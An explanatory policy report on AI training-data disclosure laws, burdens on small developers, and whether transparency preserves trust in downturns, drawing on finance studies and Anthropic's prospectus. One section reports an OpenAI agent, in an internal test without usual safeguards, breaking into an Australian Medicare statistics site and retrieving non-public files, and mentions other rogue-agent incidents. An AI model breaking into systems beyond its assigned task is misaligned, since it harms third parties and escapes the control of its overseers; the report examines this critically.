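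When legislators decide what to require, they should give less weight to developers' losses from copyright claims than to their losses from exposed trade secrets. If a developer used pirated books, the money it loses when authors find out goes to people it has wronged. Keeping the source secret would also give it an unfair advantage over a company such as Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data. The case for caution about requiring disclosure is stronger when the law is unsettled. A developer that honestly believes its training is fair use may still spend years defending it in court, and the risk of those legal bills will keep some lawful companies from disclosing their data until courts clarify the law.

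### Small developers

Popular AI notes that AB 2013 has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. The law applies to individuals as well as companies, and to anyone who substantially modifies a system and offers it to the public. Two people who fine-tune an open-weight model to give gardening advice may therefore have to publish a summary of the training data, even though they may know nothing about the data used to train the original model. Judge Bernal left open whether the law covers systems that incorporate another company's model.

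The EU is more lenient with such projects. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less.

Smaller companies that train their own models still have to complete the EU form, but they never have to list more than 1,000 websites. This limit probably saves them little work, since software can produce a much longer list in minutes. It mainly helps them by letting them reveal much less to rivals and to people who might sue.

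Fixed costs matter more to small companies. If lawyers and engineers charged $50,000 to prepare a summary, that would be 10% of yearly revenue for a company that brings in $500,000, but only 0.001% for one that brings in $5 billion. A California summary could cost far less, because a small company can write a page as general as OpenAI's. Small teams have also completed the more detailed EU form.

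A small company may find it harder than a large one to protect its secrets. OpenAI can describe hundreds of sources as "publicly available" data without naming any of them. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the "sources or owners" of their datasets, and a start-up whose only advantage is a collection of repair manuals from one manufacturer would give away most of its strategy by naming the owner. California could let small developers describe such a source publicly by type and name it confidentially to the attorney general. Rivals would then learn that the start-up used repair manuals, but not whose. Hattingh suggests more generally that disclosure to regulators could meet some of the public interest.

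## Does disclosure build trust that lasts through a market downturn?

California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that greater transparency can advance public trust. A stronger claim is that a company that is open in good times will keep its customers, lenders and investors through a downturn.

Frontier AI developers have had little chance to test whether disclosure builds trust that lasts through a market downturn. OpenAI has no listed shares, and Anthropic's began trading only on November 19, 2026. Google and Meta have been listed for years, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so their share prices are a poor measure of trust in their models. The evidence on downturns in this section therefore comes mostly from banks and other industries, and applies to AI developers only by analogy.

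### Trust and well-founded trust

*Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance* (Lins, Servaes and Tamayo, 2016), a study of companies in the 2008 financial crisis, uses a common definition of trust. You trust a company if you expect it to help you, or at least not harm you, whether or not you can monitor it. That trust is well founded if the company would in fact behave that way, so honest disclosure should lower trust in an unsafe developer.

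Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer's safeguards are sound. An outside assessor runs a test that sound safeguards pass 90% of the time and unsound ones pass 30% of the time, and publishes the result. If the developer passes, the hospital should now believe that the safeguards are sound with probability

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875, or 87.5%.

If the developer fails the test, the same calculation gives 25%. The developer has a 72% chance of passing, so the hospital's average trust after the test is 0.72 × 87.5% + 0.28 × 25% = 70%, the same as before.

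This holds for any test, if the hospital's original estimate was reasonable and it reads the result correctly. Disclosure then moves trust from unsound developers to sound ones without raising the total. The total can still rise for good reasons, for instance if people were too suspicious at first, or if developers improve their safeguards because they know the results will be public. But if a disclosure law raised trust in every developer, sound or unsound, that would be worrying, because it would suggest that people were reassured by the documents' existence and paid little attention to their contents.

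### What experiments have found

There is some evidence that disclosure increases trust. *In AI We Trust?* describes a 2019 experiment in which people rated the trustworthiness of decision-making processes that used AI. Only some descriptions included information about how developers had trained and tested the model. At least 199 people took part, judging by the numbers attached to participants' comments. Information about training and testing strongly raised ratings of both trustworthiness and technical competence. Information about the decisions the process had made for other people raised ratings only slightly.

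One participant found it "disconcerting" that the training data was not available. That is a sensible reaction, but the study compared having information with not having it, so it doesn't show whether people would have trusted a badly tested model less than a well-tested one. A developer that wanted higher ratings could take the result as a reason to publish something about its data, however bland.

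In a later experiment, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared people's trust in AI generally with their trust in a particular biased model after using it. The bias was direct when the model used a protected characteristic such as gender, and indirect when it used something that tends to go with that characteristic, as some occupations do with gender. Participants saw explanations of the model's decisions, disclosures about its bias, or both.

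When the bias was indirect, the fuller disclosures often made people less confident in the system, less comfortable about the safety of relying on it and warier of it, as honest disclosure should. When the bias was direct, disclosure generally made no difference to trust. Perhaps people could already see that bias for themselves, or didn't care enough about it to change their ratings. Because the experiment tested several kinds of disclosure against several measures of trust, one or two of the effects could be due to chance.

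Participants in both experiments had nothing at stake and answered questions about systems that make a single kind of decision. Somebody who uses a chatbot every day has other evidence about it and might pay less attention to a disclosure document. Neither experiment followed people long enough to show whether a change in trust would last.

Trust may also depend on who does the disclosing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that argues for outside audits of AI companies, cites polling in which Americans preferred assessments by independent experts to companies' own assessments, and even to direct testing by the government. A poll is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour, but the preference is reasonable because a company that assesses itself can choose what to report.

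### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test of a model without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

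| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 or 19, depending on the time zone | the agent gets into the site and retrieves public and non-public files |
| by August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11 | staff at the agency that runs the site notice the email |
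| September 16 | OpenAI publishes six other cases of misbehaving agents |
| about September 19 | the prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| September 24, Australian time | the government has made the breach public |

The data was not very sensitive. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the non-public material consisted of things like aggregate statistics and file names. Much of the anger was about the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable. He also called the breach itself "obviously unacceptable", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), so earlier notice wouldn't have prevented a row.

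Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, about 55 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident and about 29 afterwards. The first delay should lower trust in OpenAI's monitoring, because it shows the company was slow to notice what its own agent had done. The second delay bears on its openness. OpenAI said it spent those days "validating and investigating the facts". That takes time, but a short warning that the facts were still uncertain would have let the agency start looking for the hole in its own system. If California's 15-day deadline had covered a breach like this one, it would have expired at least two weeks before OpenAI sent the email.

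OpenAI made matters worse on September 16 by publishing six cases alongside a new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. By then it had known about the Medicare breach for at least a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the framework puts cases affecting a third party on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Some delay is reasonable while the victim still has a security hole to close, but readers of the six reports had no way of knowing that OpenAI was holding back a case involving a government. Stating how many cases were on the Slow Track would not have helped an attacker, and the news a week later would have damaged the framework's credibility less.

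OpenAI kept publishing cases and had released 19 by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It disclosed the Hugging Face hack much faster, in July, the same month it happened. Despite this prompt disclosure, the hack led to an outside investigation and formal questions from the European Commission.

The Hugging Face hack was arguably more serious than the Medicare breach, and its victim was a company, so comparing the reactions to them can't show how much of Australia's anger the delay caused. The Medicare breach does show that a late disclosure, unlike a prompt one, raises the question of what else the company knows. Albanese's government set up a taskforce to investigate, and its findings will inform Australia's planned AI legislation.

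### How hidden bad news can cause a crash

In *R-Squared Around the World*, Jin and Myers (2004) model what happens when a company hides bad news. Its managers can see all of its cash flow, while investors see only part. Managers keep some of the cash for themselves, and they keep more when the hidden news is good. When it is bad, they keep less so that they can go on paying investors what investors expect. But managers will absorb only limited losses. After a long enough run of hidden bad news, they stop absorbing them, all the bad news comes out at once, and the share price collapses.

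In the model, managers don't simply report bad news as it arrives because investors wouldn't believe them. Managers who could keep whatever they didn't pay out would always claim to have little to pay. Investors believe bad news only when reporting it leaves the managers worse off, for example because they must pay for a credible audit or lose their jobs.

A lender can make such a collapse worse. Suppose a company loses 2 in each of five quarters, and its loan agreement lets the lender demand repayment if the company reports a loss of more than 8 in any one quarter. If the company reports each loss as it occurs, it never comes near the limit. If it hides the first four losses and has to report all five in the fifth quarter, it reports a loss of 10 and the lender can demand repayment. The company has lost the same amount either way, but in the second case it also has to find the cash to repay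 the lender when other lenders trust it least.

The outcome depends on how the limit works. If it applied to total losses, the open company would also break it in the fifth quarter, but its lender would have seen the total rise from 2 to 8 and the two could have renegotiated. The example also assumes that losses continue. If the company had lost 2 in each of the first two quarters and then gained 4, it could have hidden the losses and recovered without its lender finding out, whereas disclosing them might have driven away a nervous lender over a temporary problem. Hiding bad news is a gamble that it will be temporary, which helps explain why managers do it.

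Jin and Myers tested the theory on share prices in 43 countries, some for only part of the period from 1990 to 2001. Sudden collapses were more common in countries where respondents to a business survey thought companies disclosed less. They had little success with measures based on accounting rules, such as how many key figures companies put in their financial statements, and they note that accounting figures can be "meaningless or misleading". The length of an AI developer's system cards may likewise be a poor measure of its openness.

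In *Opaque Financial Reports, R-Square, and Crash Risk*, Hutton, Marcus and Tehranian (2008) measured the opacity of individual American companies by looking for signs that managers had manipulated reported earnings. The stock prices of opaque companies were more likely to crash. This link seemed to fade after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on financial reporting, and they suggest that companies either could hide less under the new law or were manipulating their earnings less.

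Later work casts doubt on whether there was ever much of a link between opacity and crashes. *A Critique of the Agency Theory Viewpoint of Stock Price Crash Risk* (Andreou, Lambertides and Magidou, 2022) used 109,311 yearly observations of US companies from 1974 to 2019. It counted a crash when a company's weekly return, after removing movements in the market and its industry, fell more than 3.09 standard deviations below its average for the year. If returns followed a normal distribution, about 5% of companies would have such a week in any year. The actual share rose from 5.5% in 1950 to 23% in 2019. Opacity fell in the last decade of that period while crashes became more common, and it did not significantly predict a crash in the following year, either before or after Sarbanes-Oxley.

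The theory is coherent, but the evidence for it is mixed, and it would be unsafe to promise an AI developer that openness will protect it from a crash. These studies also deliberately remove market-wide movements from share prices, so they can't show what happens to an open company when the whole market falls.

### Trusted companies in 2008 and 2020

Lins and colleagues studied this question using data on 1,673 US companies outside finance from August 2008 to March 2009, when banks were failing and public trust in business had dropped sharply. They used ratings of corporate social responsibility (CSR) as a stand-in for how much people trusted each company. CSR covers matters such as how a company treats its workers, its local community and the environment.

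After allowing for companies' finances and other characteristics, they found that companies in the best-rated quarter had returns about 4.5 percentage points higher than those in the worst-rated quarter. The gap was about 7.3 points when returns were measured against what each company's usual movement with the market would predict. About 4.8 of those 7.3 points separated the worst quarter from the next worst. Investors seem to have punished companies with poor reputations more than they rewarded those with excellent ones.

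Well-rated companies also had higher profits and sales growth during the crisis, and they could borrow more. Amiraslani, Lins and colleagues (2021) found in *Trust, Social Capital, and the Bond Market Benefits of ESG Performance* that these companies borrowed at lower rates relative to safe debt and for longer periods.

Lins and colleagues tested whether trust explained the advantage. It did not appear between July 2007 and July 2008, when credit was already tight but trust had not yet collapsed, and it did not continue after the crisis. It was also stronger in parts of the US where more people say that others can be trusted. They then studied a smaller sample of 412 companies in the period after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. The result depended on how they measured CSR. Companies with positive ratings did 7.3 points better than those with negative ones, but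 a finer scale showed no significant effect.

The study is good evidence that a reputation for decency can help a company in a crisis of trust, but it is not evidence about disclosure. It tested whether CSR ratings were a proxy for transparent reporting and found no sign that they were. Good conduct was also expensive. A typical company in the top quarter of CSR ratings spent about $45 million a year more on overheads than a similar one in the bottom quarter. An AI developer could publish a great deal without spending anything like that on safety, and these results give no reason to think investors would stand by it.

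The COVID-19 crash in early 2020 was another test of the idea, and *ESG did not immunize stocks during the COVID-19 crisis*, by Demers, Hendrikse and colleagues, found no support for it. ESG scores rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. After the study controlled for industry, risk, financial position and investment in intangible assets such as research, the scores did not help explain which shares held up, though intangible assets did. Companies with strong research programmes may also tend to have good ESG scores, so an analysis that left out intangible assets could easily attribute the effect of research to the scores. Other studies disagree about 2020, and a review of them in *Is investing in the renewable energy stock market both financially and ESG efficient?* concludes that there is no consensus.

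One possible explanation for the difference between the two crises is that trust matters when distrust caused the downturn. In 2008 people doubted what companies told them, whereas in 2020 they were worried about a virus. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. It suggests that the cause of an AI downturn would matter a lot. A good disclosure record might help other developers if investors fled after one developer concealed a serious accident, but it might make no difference if they fled because developers had built too many data centres.

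### Secrets that calm a panic

The strongest evidence that disclosure itself can help in a crisis comes from American banks. In February 2009 the government announced stress tests for the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of US banking assets. Supervisors used the same assumptions to estimate how much each bank would lose if the recession became unexpectedly severe, and published both the method and the results. Any bank without enough capital to survive those losses had to raise more.

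In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) compared nine banks that turned out to have capital gaps with nine that didn't, leaving out one whose shares weren't traded. Before the results appeared, investors had largely worked out which banks were weak, but not how weak. After allowing for what investors expected, the study found that the shares of banks with larger gaps did worse when the results came out. The weak banks' shares still rose as a group, perhaps because the gaps were smaller than investors had feared.

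This evidence supports precise disclosure much more than disclosure in general. Investors learned little from a list of weak banks but much from the numbers. An AI developer's statement that its safeguards are "appropriate" is even less informative than the list. The three researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that helped run the tests, so they had some reason to view the tests favorably. A journal later published their findings as *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014).

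The government also backed the disclosure by promising capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. In late February, weeks before any results, the Federal Reserve's chairman indicated that the tests would not be a pretext for nationalising weak banks, and officials explained the terms of the capital. The weak banks' shares rose, and the cost of insuring their debt fell sharply. Without that backing, publishing each bank's capital shortfall might have started a run on the banks with the largest ones. No government has promised to make up the shortfall if an AI developer turns out not to have enough money or safeguards.

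During the crisis, the same central bank withheld the names of banks that borrowed from some of its emergency programmes. It wanted to spare them the stigma, and a bank that feared exposure might not have borrowed.

*Banks as Secret Keepers* (Dang, Gorton and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general argument for secrecy. A depositor wants a claim that will be worth the same amount whenever they need it. Suppose a bank takes a deposit of 100 and lends it to a project that will eventually repay either 140 or 60, with equal chances. If nobody knows how the project is going, a depositor who needs 100 early can get it, because a new depositor will pay 100 for a claim worth 100 on average. If news about the project gets out, the claim becomes worth either 140 or 60. The news creates no wealth, and half the time it leaves the first depositor unable to get the 100 they were counting on.

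The argument for secrecy works for bank deposits but applies poorly to AI safety. People who buy shares in an AI developer already accept that the price will move, and a hospital that uses a model needs it to work, which secrecy does nothing to ensure. The project in the example also repays the same amount whether or not anyone is watching it, whereas someone who knows about a dangerous flaw in a model may be able to fix or avoid it. If the flaw does cause harm, many of the victims will be people who never invested in the company.

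Secrecy also works only while nobody has a reason to investigate, and a crisis gives many people a reason. Gelos and Wei (2005), in *Transparency and International Portfolio Holdings*, found that investment funds were more likely to pull out of less transparent countries during crises. The finding may not hold for individual companies, but it suggests that investors who can't tell sound investments from bad ones in a crisis will sometimes pull out.

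### DeepSeek's effect on share prices

AI-related shares have already fallen sharply once after a developer's disclosure. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train frontier models, lost 17% of its value, or about $590 billion. A week earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million. Investors worried that developers would need far fewer chips than expected.

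DeepSeek had published its cost figure in a technical report a month before investors noticed it. The figure left out earlier research and experiments, and many investors misread it. A fuller account of the company's total spending might have caused less alarm.

The fall is very weak evidence of whether openness protects a developer. The bad news for Nvidia came from another company, and nobody had accused Nvidia of hiding anything. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded, so they had no share price to compare. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 4% that day while Meta gained about 2%. Meta was then releasing its models' weights while Google kept Gemini's closed, but two companies on one day are too few to show that openness made the difference. A simpler explanation for Meta's gain is that it was spending heavily on AI and had no cloud business to protect, so cheaper AI looked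 like good news.

In October 2026, reports put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, which was slow growth by its standards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* uses prediction markets to estimate that the company lost only about 4% of its expected value on the news, and attributes the small loss to people already knowing that Anthropic had been through a rough patch. This small example fits the idea that bad news does less damage when people can see it coming, though they mostly saw it coming from how good the models were, which the company didn't have to disclose.

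### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 is the fullest account a frontier developer has given of how a downturn could hurt it. Its risk section is more than twice as long as the one in SpaceX's, by the page counts in Boston 25 News. Length alone isn't a sign of unusual candour. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, observes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. They have a legal reason to, since shareholders will find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about.

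Customers mostly pay Anthropic based on usage, while long contracts fix many of its costs. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth than expected could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing agreements. This is a real case of the lender's limit described in the earlier example.

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. It will also pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computing capacity is available, which it expected in December 2026. Those monthly payments come to $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, more than its revenue of about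 $67 billion a year at the third quarter's rate.

Anthropic has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, so it is not close to running out of money. In its filing, it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of that was an accounting effect. The company had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares, and the amount it owed on paper rose with its value. Its cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion. The reported loss was accurate, but a reader who saw only that figure would have been much more worried than the facts justified.

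Anthropic could quickly lose a large share of its revenue if just two customers became worried about the company. Those customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025 and had not signed long-term contracts, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), which describes a September draft of the prospectus.

The prospectus also warns that, even if Anthropic's own models cause no harm, a serious incident at any frontier developer "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry". If that is right, Anthropic can't fully protect itself by being open, because investors frightened by an accident elsewhere might sell before reading its risk reports. The results from 2008 are a little more encouraging, since they suggest that investors distinguish companies with good reputations from those with bad ones, even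 in a panic. The best-rated companies still lost money for their shareholders that winter, but less than the others did.

### When money is short

A developer in financial trouble can't easily cut what it owes for chips, so it will look at costs it can control, such as staff, free access for outside researchers, and computing power for safety tests. Cutting safety staff would save very little. If a developer employed 300 of them at $1 million each per year, the $300 million would cover about three days of Anthropic's payments to SpaceXAI. Cutting the computing power for safety tests is more tempting, because the same chips could serve paying customers.

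In March 2023, after a bad year for technology shares, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Microsoft kept its central office for responsible AI, so it still had written rules, but fewer people to help staff follow them. Outsiders reading only its published principles would have seen no change. A developer could reveal this kind of cut by reporting each year how many people and how much computing power it devotes to safety.

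Outside assessors face a different danger. METR accepts no money from AI companies, so a developer can't cut its budget, but it still depends on other funders. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the staff of its charitable Future Fund, a large new source of money for AI safety research, resigned. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. An assessor whose donors hold a lot of AI shares could lose income in the same month that developers have the most to hide. Receiving several years of funding in advance would protect an assessor better than being promised a larger amount.

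Legal duties survive a downturn better than budgets do, but they can also lapse. Illinois will require audits from 2028 whether or not a developer can comfortably afford them. However, the strictest state rules apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company whose revenue fell from $600 million to $450 million would escape most of them the following year, just when it had a stronger motive to save money on safety. Legislators could prevent this by keeping the duties in force for a few years after a company falls below the threshold.

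Fully open projects might do better than the companies in one respect, because renting chips would probably get cheaper if developers stopped buying so many. If the price fell from $2 an hour to $1, each training run in the experiment that filtered dangerous biology out of the training data would cost about $22,000 instead of $44,000, and a university with the same budget could run twice as many. But most fully open projects depend on governments and charities, which may cut spending in a recession.
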